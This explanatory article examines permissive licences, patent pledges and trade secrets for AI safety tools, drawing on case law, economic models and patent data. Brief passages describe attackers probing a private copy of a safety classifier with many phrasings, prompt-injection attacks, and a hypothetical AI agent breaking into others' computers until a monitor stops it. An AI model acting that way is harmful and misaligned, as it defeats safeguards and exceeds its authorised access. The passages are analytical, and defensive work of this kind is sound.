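# Open-by-default intellectual property for AI safety research: permissive licences and patent non-aggression pledges

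## What the law protects by default, and what "open by default" changes

Open-by-default intellectual property is a policy under which a research funder or developer releases its results for anyone to use, and must give a reason before keeping any closed. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, such a policy typically combines a permissive copyright licence for software, an attribution licence for writing, and a public promise not to sue over patents. The clearest case is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK public research funder ARIA.

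The policy needs several instruments because several legal rights can apply to one piece of research. Suppose a university team writes a tool that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The tool sends a model a few thousand prompts, records what the model does, and flags abnormal actions. Copyright covers the code from the moment the team saves it. A patent on the testing method exists only if someone applies for it and a patent office grants it. Anything the team keeps to itself, such as the prompts, may count as a trade secret until somebody publishes it.

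### Copyright

Under the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright*, copyright protects an original work once its author has fixed it in a tangible medium, such as a file on a disk, without the team filling in a form. The copyright owner can then forbid others to copy, adapt or distribute the code. The owner may not be the team, though. Protocol Labs, a company that develops open-source software, points out in its intellectual property policy that employees may have signed an agreement passing their copyright to their employer, and a university may have a similar claim on code that its staff write.

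According to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*, a help page of the code-hosting site, an author who publishes code without a licence retains all rights, even on a public website, and nobody else may reproduce the code, distribute it or make derivative works from it. If the team uploads its tool without a licence file, GitHub's terms of service let a researcher at another laboratory read it and "fork" it (make a linked copy within the site), but give no permission to use it, modify it or pass it on. Exceptions to copyright may help in particular situations, but GitHub's *No License*, a guide for developers, warns that they fall short of what collaborators usually want. Outside contributors each hold the copyright in what they wrote, so without a licence even the original team may lack the right to distribute the whole tool.

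The same section of the U.S. Code denies copyright protection to any idea, procedure, process, system or method of operation. So a rival who reads the team's paper and writes a new tool that works the same way has not copied anything that copyright covers.

AI coding tools have made such rewrites easy, and one led to a dispute in March 2026. Chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses, had always carried the LGPL, whose conditions pass on to modified versions. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had Anthropic's Claude model rewrite the library from scratch and released the result under the permissive MIT licence. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well to claim an independent work. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker reports in *The Chardet Controversy* that the new version shared less than 1.3% structural similarity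 with any earlier release. She thinks Blanchard is probably right on copyright, since no one had pointed to protected material from the old version in the new one. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, is more cautious about the similarity score, because a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, and most people would still call it derived from the original. He expected that more rewrites of this kind might eventually bring the question before a court. Pilgrim's complaint concerned the code he had written, not the idea of guessing an encoding. The university team would likewise control its text but have little control over what the tool does.

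### Patents

A patent covers the method itself. Protocol Labs describes a patent as a government-granted right, given in exchange for disclosing an invention to the public, to prevent others from using that invention for a limited time. The owner of a patent on the team's method could stop a developer from using it even if the developer had worked it out alone, without seeing the team's code.

Columbia University has owned something close to this. Its patents describe a way to detect malicious software, and the facts appear in the Federal Circuit's *Trustees of Columbia University v. Gen Digital Inc* (2026), an opinion of the US appeals court that hears patent cases. The central claim has three steps:

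1. Run at least part of a program in an emulator, an environment in which software can monitor the program.
2. Compare a function call, meaning an action the program requests, with a model of the calls it normally makes. At least two models, created on different computers, must go into that model.
3. Identify the call as anomalous on the basis of the comparison.

Put an AI agent in place of the program and the claim comes near to describing the team's tool.

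Columbia sued the company behind the Norton antivirus products in 2013. A jury found wilful infringement and awarded $185,112,727, and the trial judge multiplied the award by 2.6, bringing it to $481 million according to Reuters' *Gen Digital overturns $481 million patent award in Columbia University lawsuit* (2026). Infringement depended on how the product worked, so Columbia did not have to show that Norton had copied any code. Its expert testified that a feature of Norton's software, running on a computer, permitted the monitoring and selective execution of programs, and that was enough to match the claim's "emulator".

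On 11 March 2026 the Federal Circuit threw out the judgment over whether the law allows such patents at all, though it saw no error in the finding of infringement. US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas. They first ask whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if it is, they then ask whether its elements add an "inventive concept" that amounts to more than the idea. Columbia had conceded that emulators were conventional and that dividing a task among several computers was an abstract idea. It argued that its method was new because it emulated only selected parts of a program, but the judges replied that the claims did not require this. They held the claims abstract at the first step and sent the second step back to the trial court, so the patents' validity is still undecided more than a decade after Columbia sued.

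In the United States, the team's own application may fare better at the patent office than in the courts. Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026) reviews two rulings in which the Federal Circuit rejected generic uses of machine learning. In *Recentive*, from April 2025, the court refused claims that merely applied established methods to a new kind of data. In *Dental Monitoring*, from July 2026, it ruled against the patent despite a requirement to train on more than 1,000 dental images. Under these rulings, a claim that amounts to "train a classifier to spot dangerous outputs" looks weak, while a claim to a specific new mechanism has a better chance. The patent office has become more receptive. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* describes claims that explain how a model is trained, or how its architecture improves performance, as now more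 likely to survive examination. Attorneys who spoke to Davis (2026), in *Even As USPTO Touts 'Open Door,' AI Faces Eligibility Hurdles*, agreed that prospects had improved but still found the office hard to persuade. If the office grants patents that the courts may later strike down, people who use safety tools will face claims of doubtful validity that are expensive to test in court.

The UK changed its own test in 2026 with the Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*, which concerned a neural network that recommends music and other media files. The judges held that a neural network is a computer program, which UK law excludes from patents "as such", but that a claim escapes this exclusion if it involves any physical hardware, however mundane. Under the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the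 Patents Act 1977* (2026), examiners therefore treat a claim as escaping the exclusion if it merely refers to the use of a computer. The harder test comes later, when they ask whether the invention is inventive and ignore every feature that does not help to solve a technical problem. The team's tool would easily escape the exclusion. Whether it passes the later test could depend largely on whether an examiner regards sorting dangerous from harmless behaviour as technical, and the judges gave little guidance on this because they sent the case back without deciding which features to ignore.

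A copyright licence alone may not make a tool legally safe to use, because a patent may also cover what the tool does. Suppose the university patents the testing method, and the team then posts its code under a licence that deals only with copyright. A start-up has permission to copy the code, but running it carries out the patented method, which nobody has expressly allowed the start-up to do. The university could sue, and so could a company that later bought the patent. The start-up could argue that the licence implied permission, but it would have to do so in court.

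Some software licences address the problem with a patent grant, a clause in which contributors also license their own patents on what they contribute. Protocol Labs cites this grant as a reason for offering its code under both the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences. The grant covers only the contributors' own patents, so if the team's tool fell within Columbia's patent claims, a licence from the team could not protect users from Columbia.

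### Trade secrets

The third right, trade secret protection, depends on keeping information secret. *Trade Secret—Defined*, the Ninth Circuit's model US jury instruction, requires that the information is actually secret, that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that it has economic value because it is secret. The team's prompts could meet these conditions. A developer who has the questions in advance can train a model to pass, so an organisation that sells safety testing has a commercial reason to keep its questions secret.

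The owner of a trade secret can forbid much less than the owner of a patent. Under the U.S. Code (2021), improper ways of obtaining a secret include theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of confidence, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation. European Union law is similar. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists independent discovery and the testing of a publicly available product among the lawful routes under it. A company that submitted its own model to the team's testing service, recorded the incoming prompts and rebuilt the collection might therefore be acting lawfully, at least if it had signed no contract forbidding this.

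Publication ends a trade secret, because information that anyone can download is no longer secret. It does not affect copyright. A patent requires publication, so the team cannot both patent a method and keep it secret. An invention must also be new to earn a patent, so if the team publishes its paper before anyone files an application, examiners can cite the paper against the team's own application.

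### Open by default

If a team makes no decision, its tool stays closed. Copyright restricts reuse of the code, and the prompts stay on a private server. To open the tool, someone has to find out who owns it, choose a licence, get the owner's agreement and decide what to do about any patents. That work may never get done, even if no one objects to sharing.

Under an open-by-default rule, a team needs a reason to withhold its work rather than to release it. Protocol Labs has written such a rule for its own software, under which all new code is released under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences by default. A team that wants different terms must first notify the project's contributors and let them discuss the change. If they agree, they write a short explanation of whether the other licence meaningfully advances the company's mission and whether a more open licence would make the same goal excessively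 difficult to reach. Colleagues then have a week to respond. If any contributor, or at least 20% of the organisation, still disagrees, the company holds an internal hearing.

An open-by-default rule binds the people inside an organisation but does not change the law. Copyright still arises when a programmer saves a file, and an outsider who finds the code without a licence cannot safely rely on a policy announced elsewhere. The organisation therefore has to carry out the rule through legal instruments that outsiders can hold it to. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows nearly any use of the code, including in closed products. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, allows free use on condition that anyone who distributes software built on the code releases that software on the same terms. A patent non-aggression pledge is a patent holder's public promise not to enforce its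 patents except against parties that attack first.

Releasing work openly is also harder to undo than keeping it closed. A copyright holder cannot take back a permissive licence on code already released, as Protocol Labs reminds its contributors, and can only choose new terms for future work. Making a public repository private afterwards does little to help because, according to GitHub, other people's forks and local copies continue to exist.

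### Safety infrastructure

Arguments for open release often concern safety infrastructure, the shared tools that safety work depends on, including test frameworks, monitoring software, safety classifiers (models that label content as safe or unsafe) and proof checkers (programs that verify mathematical proofs). The university's testing tool would count as safety infrastructure if other groups built on it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) maps such tools by the stage at which a developer needs them, from data collection through filtering and evaluation to monitoring. Its list includes Llama Guard, a language model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. PyRIT is an open framework that automates the search for security and safety risks in generative AI systems. HarmBench provides a standard way to evaluate automated red teaming, which means attacking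 a model to find its weaknesses. Columbia University and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, have launched ROOST, which develops and maintains open-source building blocks for safety.

Some of the tools on the same list are closed, for different reasons. Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, has a dataset of prompts and settings known to make image generators produce abuse material. It gives access only to people it approves, because a public copy would show others how to make such material. PhotoDNA, a tool that recognises known abuse images, requires Microsoft's permission, and François and colleagues count such restrictions among the gaps that developers face. The university team would have to make a similar judgement within a single project. Under an open-by-default rule, it would publish the code that runs the tests but would have to justify withholding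 the prompts.

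## The case for giving safety research away, and the case against

Under an open-by-default rule, anyone who wants to withhold a safety tool has to justify it. In most industries nobody asks the owner of an invention to justify charging for it, so a funder that adopts the rule needs grounds for treating safety work differently. Defenders of the rule usually give four reasons. Safety tools benefit people who did not pay for them, and charging for the tools shuts out users who would have gained. Openness also lets outsiders inspect what a company wants them to trust, and lets rival companies all adopt the same safeguard. Critics answer that somebody has to pay for the work, and that openness can also speed up AI development or help attackers.

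### Five firms and one tool

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), calls software and knowledge about algorithms non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Economists call a non-rival good a public good if people who do not pay cannot be excluded from it. A safety tool does not quite qualify, since its owner can exclude people through copyright or a patent, but the safety it produces often does. If a company runs a monitor that stops its AI agent from breaking into other people's computers, it makes the owners of those computers safer but has no way to bill them. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask whether this framework suits the field as a whole, and compare AI safety with climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

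Suppose five firms would gain 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from using a tool, and each firm that adopts it also benefits outsiders by 4. A seller charges every firm the same price, and a firm buys if its own gain is at least the price.

| Price | Firms that adopt | Seller's revenue | Benefit to adopters and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
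| 1 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 35 |

The seller does best at a price of 3, with three buyers and revenue of 9. If the tool costs 8 to build, the seller makes a profit of 1, and the total net benefit is 24 minus 8, or 16. If someone builds the same tool and gives it away, all five firms adopt it and the net benefit is 35 minus 8, or 27. Giving the tool away therefore adds 11, of which 3 goes to the two firms that the price kept out and 8 goes to outsiders who were never in the market.

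If the tool costs 12 to build, no seller will build it, because the most a seller can earn from it is 9. Releasing it for free would still yield 23, so someone has to fund it.

The example puts the seller at a disadvantage by allowing only one price. A seller who could charge each firm exactly what the tool was worth to it would collect 15, serve all five and build the tool even at a cost of 12. The net benefit would then be 23, the same as under free release. Software companies partly do this by offering discounts to small customers, but they have to guess what each customer would pay. In the table, a price of 1 also reaches everyone and recovers 5 of the cost. Charging nothing makes more sense when some users could pay almost nothing, such as a student testing a small model, or when collecting the money costs more than it brings in.

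A funder could also leave the tool with the seller and pay a subsidy on each sale. The subsidy would have to exceed 3 per sale, or 15 in all, to make 1 the seller's most profitable price, whereas paying for the tool outright costs 12.

The case for free release depends heavily on the outsiders' benefit of 4, which nobody can observe directly. If the tool costs 8, free release is still better than sale without that benefit, by 7 to 4. If the tool costs 16, free release yields a net benefit of 19 with the outsiders' gain and a net loss of 1 without it. The decision to fund an expensive tool therefore depends on an estimate of how much harm it will prevent.

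Even a tool that is given away costs something to use. If installing it took staff time worth 2, the firm that gains only 1 from it would turn it down even as a gift. François and colleagues report that safety tools often duplicate one another and do not work together, which adds to the time and cost of deploying them. Economists have studied whether free access raises adoption in practice, using patents that their owners opened to others.

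### What outsiders can check

A company that sells a safety classifier asks its customers, and often the public, to believe that it works, and outsiders can test that claim better if they have the tool itself. François and colleagues give an example from content filters. Average precision, a standard measure of a filter's accuracy, requires the probability that the filter assigns to each item, not only its final classification. Some commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure interface, did not give developers those probabilities, so outsiders could not calculate average precision.

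Bostrom argues that outside checks matter more for safety than for performance. Developers get frequent, objective feedback on what their system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' optimism. Bostrom adds that outside researchers and their funders are also more likely than insiders to spend their effort on safety, because it is a public good. But he notes that the opposite can be true of an unusually altruistic group, which might dilute its focus by letting less conscientious people join.

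Inspection does not always require a free licence, however. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving researchers and auditors structured access, in which the developer controls what each person can see and do. A company could let auditors examine its classifier under contract and charge everyone else. But the company then chooses its own inspectors and can end the arrangement at any time. An auditor who finds a flaw also needs permission to change the code to fix it. Inspection is therefore a good reason to publish the code and let people run and modify it, but a weaker reason to let competitors sell products that use it.

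### The same safeguard for rivals

An AI company is reluctant to build its safety system around a product licensed from a competitor, which could raise the price or withdraw the product. A free tool with a permanent licence mostly removes that worry. It does the same for a small developer that could not have built the tool itself.

Free sharing lets developers obtain a safeguard at no cost, but they still have to pay to run it. Bostrom imagines a safe AI system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a developer that uses the safe system may lose its lead to one that does not, even if both have the safe design. The argument about rivals is therefore strongest for safeguards that are cheap to run, such as a set of tests that a company runs once before releasing a model. Sharing helps less with a monitor that doubles the computing bill, and companies may need a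 rule or an agreement that binds all of them.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. Bostrom warns that AI systems built from one template may all have the same flaw in their controls, and that open development makes such copying more likely. If every chatbot used the same open classifier, a wording that got past it in one product would probably get past it in the others. François and colleagues say open tools have the advantage of giving developers full control and sparing them unexpected vendor updates. But Seger and colleagues, writing about open models, point out that the original developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it.

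### Who pays

The traditional defence of exclusive rights, which Bostrom traces to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, accepts that monopoly prices do harm in the short run by excluding some users, but holds that the profits pay for future inventions. In the example with five firms, a seller builds the tool at a cost of 8 without anyone having to raise funds. If a law forbade selling safety tools and no funder stepped in, the tool would not be built and the net benefit of 16 would be lost.

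Bostrom points out that developers can still benefit from their work without exclusive rights. Copying an idea takes time, so the originator has a head start. A firm can give its software away and sell support for it, and a programmer can show off skill to future employers. Openness also spares developers the cost of negotiating over patents and repeating one another's work. He finds that a general rule in favour of openness would have an ambiguous overall effect.

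Bostrom is more favourable to a single funder choosing openness, because this leaves everyone else's rewards in place. Even there, he cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some conditions, philanthropic research crowds out so much commercial innovation that growth and welfare fall. He thinks free release is most likely to speed progress when the research concerns theory or methods, rather than a product that competes directly with commercial ones. In safety work, this makes a clearer case for releasing a method for evaluating models than for releasing a finished content filter. A subsidised filter might put out of business a company that would have kept improving its own.

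The comparison also depends on upkeep. François and colleagues note that new uses and new risks appear so quickly that developers struggle to keep their safety tools up to date. If the tool that costs 8 to build needs a further 1 for upkeep, the seller's revenue of 9 just covers both, and the net benefit of sale is 15. If a funder releases the tool free and pays for the upkeep, the net benefit is 26. If the funder pays only for the building, free release is still better than sale as long as the tool keeps at least about two-thirds of its usefulness. A mathematical proof checker might stay that useful for years without upkeep, but a filter trained on last year's attacks might not.

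### What a market pays for safety

Companies that compete for customers may have their own reasons to pay for safety, which would leave a funder with less to add. Tsoy (2026) models those reasons in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a paper from INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia. In this setup, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot cuts their costs but occasionally gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training that makes such accidents rarer.

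The game has four steps. The provider decides how much safety data to collect, and then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency decides how much data of its own to add. Finally the agencies compete by choosing how much to produce. An agency's cost for each unit it produces is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the penalty for imperfect training. The agency's own data is *k* and the provider's is *n*. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it fits the agency's particular task less well, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates.

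Each agency adds data until the last item saves only as much as it costs. Tsoy finds that the agencies generally buy more safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with lower costs takes customers from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry. Tsoy gives formulas rather than estimates. With plausible values of five agencies, services that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the agencies buy about 1.5 times the level of safety that would maximise their joint profit.

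Joint profit is a low standard because it leaves out the customers. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises "market welfare", which adds customers' gains from the service to joint profit. With the same five agencies, competition falls about 3% short of that level. Market welfare still leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Adding competitors does not necessarily help either, because as their number grows, each agency earns less and would buy less safety for itself.

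The provider is in a similar position to the seller with five customers. Its data makes every agency safer, but it receives only part of the gain through its fees. Suppose the provider has half of the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5. Under the formulas, as long as the agencies still add data of their own, it then collects about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The agencies would jointly gain by paying it to collect more, but each one bargains separately over its own fee. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider and recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

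In Tsoy's model, when the provider supplies more safety, the agencies cut their own spending, and the total does not rise until they have cut it to nothing. Tsoy does not model a free safety tool, but if one replaced private spending in the same way, a modest gift would save companies money without making their products any safer. Their products would become safer only if the tool were better than what they would have bought themselves. Some of the benefit of 4 per adopter in the earlier example might therefore have arisen without the gift.

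An appendix covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A firm that uses one generally ends up with less safety than a firm that pays a provider, because it gets no further shared training and has only what it buys for itself. Users of a safety tool could face the same problem if its funder releases it and then stops working on it.

In Tsoy's model, if a court or legislature shifts part of the existing liability for accidents from the agencies to the provider, nobody's safety spending or profit changes, because the provider raises its fee to cover the risk. A developer who gives a tool away has no fee to raise and will normally refuse liability altogether. A hospital or bank that wants somebody to answer for failures may therefore prefer to pay for a closed product. Another company could sell the open tool with a guarantee, provided the licence allowed commercial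 use.

These results concern ordinary errors such as toxic replies and bad advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and assumes that the firms are alike and that the language model does not let one of them drive out the rest. The exclusion of catastrophic risks matters most here, because agencies in Tsoy's model buy safety to avoid the cost of accidents. A company's own losses would be a poorer guide to how much safety it should buy if most of the harm fell on strangers, as with a language model that helped someone attack a power grid. Outside funding is also most justified in such cases.

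### Speeding up AI

Bostrom's main worry about openness concerns AI development in general. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front when the most advanced systems arrive. Suppose making such a system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a long lead can do that work and stay ahead. In a close race, a developer that does the work may lose the lead to someone less careful, and with more competitors it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

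He adds, as a smaller point, that safety research is likely to be fairly open in any case, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI research more. Safety research could then fall behind even while both advanced.

Neither point counts directly against sharing safety work, and Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. Some techniques meet that condition better than others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Tsoy lists it among the ways to make models safer, and Seger and colleagues note that this kind of training makes answers more helpful as well as less toxic. A laboratory that publishes an improvement to the method therefore helps its rivals make their products better as well as safer.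 A test for dangerous behaviour is less useful to a developer who only wants a more capable model.

Bostrom also suggests that information released long before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little to make the race closer. A project could start open and close later, but if it can do that, its openness is not a firm promise to share the benefits.

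In *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence* (2020), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, Max Reddel doubts that closing later would work. Reddel divides openness into eleven dimensions, including source code, data, safety techniques and an organisation's goals, and models how a field moves among them. The model is a variant of the Pólya process, in which someone draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour, so early draws affect the odds of later ones. Reddel adds a bias towards openness, partly because publication is hard to undo. Given enough time, the process settles at maximal openness in every dimension.

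To avoid that outcome, Reddel recommends maximal openness for safety techniques, organisational goals and the membership of ethics boards, and minimal openness for science, source code, data and development tools. The thesis takes most of its account of the effects of openness from Bostrom, so it adds little independent support for his conclusions. It does add the lock-in argument, and Reddel acknowledges how uncertain that is. The process reaches full openness only as time runs to infinity, and the bias might be tiny. The disaster he describes also requires a very fast jump from human-level AI to superintelligence, with better software rather than more hardware as the bottleneck.

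The recommendation is hard to apply to the tools that safety researchers share. Reddel counts trained models as source code, so a safety classifier should be released as widely as possible because it is a safety technique, but kept closed because it is source code. The thesis describes SafeLife, the Partnership on AI's test environment for AI agents, as a mixture of safety technique, data and development tool. A funder following the advice would have to decide case by case which category mattered more.

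Some of it is also out of date. By July 2025, when *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) surveyed the field, developers were regularly releasing powerful open-weight models that were months behind the best closed ones. Reddel and his co-authors now propose tiers of release instead of minimal openness, in which a developer opens a model once there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks.

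### Helping attackers

A safety tool can show an attacker what defenders look for. Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cited by François and colleagues, the security community generally agrees that open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who in many cases would get the tools anyway.

Seger and colleagues accept that record for ordinary software but doubt it will hold for highly capable AI models. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards or train it further to add dangerous abilities. Attackers also learn about weaknesses they would not easily have found otherwise. Fixes take time and money, and many users never install them. Seger and colleagues concluded in 2023 that existing models had arguably not reached the most dangerous level of capability, but that some future models should stay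 closed, at least at first.

Safety tools fall between ordinary software and AI models, so neither precedent covers all of them. Publishing a proof checker gives an attacker almost nothing, because knowing how it works does not make a false proof valid, and people are more likely to find its bugs if the code is public. A test framework is much like other security software. A classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs is a harder case. An attacker with a private copy can try thousands of phrasings until one gets through, and no company sees the attempts or blocks the account. Defenders can run the same search and retrain the classifier on what they find, so whether release helps them more than attackers depends on whether anyone is paid to do this work. A collection of prompts that reliably draws dangerous instructions out of a model is riskier still, because an attacker can use it unchanged.

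For doubtful cases, Seger and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gives access to a small group first and widens it as evidence comes in. A funder can open a closed classifier later but cannot recall an open one, which favours starting with limited access. Meanwhile, companies that would have used the classifier go without it, which is worst for small developers that have no other filter.

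## What AI companies patent and what they keep secret

A promise not to sue over patents helps safety researchers only if patents restrict their work. Companies are patenting AI quickly, and some own patents on safety tools. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety research outsiders would most like to use, own few patents. They can keep others from using a method by not publishing it.

### How many patents there are

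Patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier, according to *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), a release from the patent data company IFI CLAIMS. In the United States, Samsung filed 682 AI applications that year, Google 671 and Microsoft 585. OpenAI filed 27 and Anthropic 7. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* adds that neither the Chinese developer DeepSeek nor SpaceX's subsidiary xAI filed any.

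WIPO instead counts patent families, each of which is the set of filings that cover one invention in one or more countries. Patent offices published 37,808 families on generative AI in 2025, about twice the 18,862 published in 2024. Offices usually publish an application before they decide whether to grant it, so many of these families will never contain an enforceable patent.

A patent also applies only where an office has granted it, so far fewer patents matter to any one researcher. Only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 appeared in two or more jurisdictions. Inventors in China produced most of the total and usually file at home, so a laboratory in London or Boston can disregard most of these families, although some applicants add other countries later. Grants of AI patents in the United States have fallen about 7% since 2023, but applications on AI agents,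 which carry out tasks on their own, rose 40% in 2025. These applications are closely related to the tools that monitor agents.

Neither organisation counts safety methods separately or tracks the lawsuits, licence demands and abandoned projects that would show patents obstructing research. Their totals show that the field is crowded with patents, but assessing the risk to safety work requires looking at who owns which patents.

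### What OpenAI has patented

The patent consultancy PatentVest read all 69 patent families that OpenAI owned in July 2026. OpenAI filed 49 itself, none before mid-2022, and acquired the other 20 by buying two start-ups, the chip designer Rain and the database company Rockset. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) concludes that OpenAI patents its products, such as the ChatGPT editing window and the Sora video generator, and has no patent on an alignment method, meaning a way of making a model behave as its developers intend. WIPO, which had found 35 OpenAI filings by late 2025, also describes them as product-level inventions.

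PatentVest's list of the filings partly contradicts that conclusion. A pending application (US2024362421A1) covers a way to train a classifier that flags sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content, by cleaning the training data and retraining until the results settle. A granted patent (US12387007B2) covers a tool that removes personal information from text. The method trains a large model to distinguish a public figure's name in a news story from a patient's name in a medical record, then transfers that ability to a smaller model that costs less to run. Another granted patent (US12406207B2) includes automatic policy checks on the custom assistants that users build. A pending application on an agent that operates a computer (US2025348183A1) includes a safety layer that checks the agent's description of its next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. The university team that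 tests models for dangerous behaviour would want to read that application's claims before turning its tool into a live monitor.

PatentVest is right about alignment in a narrow sense. None of the 49 filings covers interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or the basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The closest is an application covering reactions, such as a thumbs-up, that a model can learn from. OpenAI published the basic method, so nobody can now patent it, though a company could still patent a new refinement.

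OpenAI has both published research on content filtering and filed a patent application for it. *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024) describes a moderation system for much the same categories as the application, including how OpenAI controls data quality and finds rare examples to train on. The paper comes with no patent licence. If the patent office grants the application and its claims cover a filter built from the paper, the filter's developer would be relying on OpenAI's statement in *Our approach to patents* (2025) that it will use its patents only defensively.

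PatentVest worked mostly from the patents' descriptions, which are usually much broader than the claims a court would enforce. Its data is also about 18 months out of date, because applications stay confidential for roughly that long. If OpenAI began patenting alignment methods in 2025, outsiders would only now be finding out.

### Safety patents in other hands

Some smaller companies have patented safety tools that they sell. Preamble, a Pittsburgh company that makes AI security software, owns a granted patent on mitigating prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads. Preamble says its staff found the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3 and reported it to OpenAI in May 2022. AI agents read web pages and emails written by strangers, so many free safety tools will need some defence against this attack. Whether a defence infringes the patent depends on the wording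 of Preamble's claims.

Others have applied for patents on training methods. Patsnap, a patent data vendor, lists Google and AI Redefined as applicants for patents on systems in which agents learn directly from human evaluators. Google's 2024 filing is an international application, so it can't be used to stop others from using the invention until a national or regional office grants a patent. Patent Leaderboard's *Systems and methods for aligning large multimodal models* (2024) records a US patent, granted on 31 December 2024, on aligning language models with field-specific principles.

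Trustwise applied for a patent under the broad title "Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Safety", but the examiner issued a final rejection because the invention was obvious in light of earlier work. In the United States, applicants can still continue after a "final" rejection. Prosecution Insights' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Safety* puts the chance of an eventual grant at 78%, which matches the share of applications this examiner has allowed over their career.

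A company like Preamble has more reason to enforce a safety patent than OpenAI does. OpenAI earns its money from models and loses little if someone else gives away a good filter, but a free filter could take customers from a company that sells one.

### When US law allows a patent on machine learning

The US test for abstract ideas, which caused problems for Columbia's malware patents, comes from *Alice v. CLS Bank*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision about a computerised way of settling financial trades. The Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make the idea patentable.

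*Recentive v. Fox* (2025) applied the test to machine learning. Recentive owned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations would show in which markets. It defended the patents by arguing that its models were trained repeatedly and adjusted as new data came in. The Federal Circuit replied that all machine learning works this way, and that doing a job faster than a person does not make a method patentable.

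The US patent office was more generous in *Ex parte Desjardins*, also from 2025. Training a model on a second task tends to damage its performance on the first, and DeepMind's application claimed a method of adjusting the model that protects what it has already learned. The office's appeal board had rejected the claims as abstract. A review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, reversed that part of the decision because the method improved how the model itself worked. In a remark quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge*, Squires warned that excluding AI as a category from the patent system would endanger American leadership in the technology. The office later made the decision binding on its examiners, but it does not bind the courts, and the law firm adds that examiners still apply the test inconsistently.

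OpenAI's moderation application is more specific than a bare claim to a safety classifier, but under *Recentive* a court might still regard its cycle of cleaning and retraining as ordinary machine learning. A method for retraining a model for a new job without weakening its refusal to help with weapons would come very close to *Desjardins*, because it changes what training does to the model. So in the United States, core alignment methods may be easier to patent than the filters that surround a model. If companies hold few patents on these methods, the law is probably not the main reason.

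### What a pledge cannot reach

A company that makes a patent pledge agrees not to sue over its patents, but it does not have to share code, data or methods. A patent owner must at least describe the invention publicly. A company that keeps its method secret discloses nothing, so others still cannot use it, and the company gives up very little by promising not to enforce patents it never applied for.

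PatentVest thinks OpenAI patents the features that competitors can see in its products and keeps the rest secret. Much safety work is out of sight; when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, customers see only the refusals. The law firm Steptoe, in *Refining IP strategy for AI models*, counts safety guardrails among an AI company's "crown jewels", along with model weights and training data. Steptoe also warns that secrecy is getting harder to maintain, because competitors are getting better at reverse-engineering models and the EU's AI Act requires companies to document more of what they do.

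If a company pledged its patents on a monitor for AI agents, an outside team trying to build an equally good one would still lack its training examples, its alarm threshold, and the record of attacks that got past it. With a published description, the team could probably write the code in a few weeks. Only a company with many users could collect the record of attacks, and doing so might take years.

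It is hard to measure how much safety research goes unpublished, because outsiders can count only what is published. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into one category.

| Subject | Share of the 80 papers |
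|---|---|
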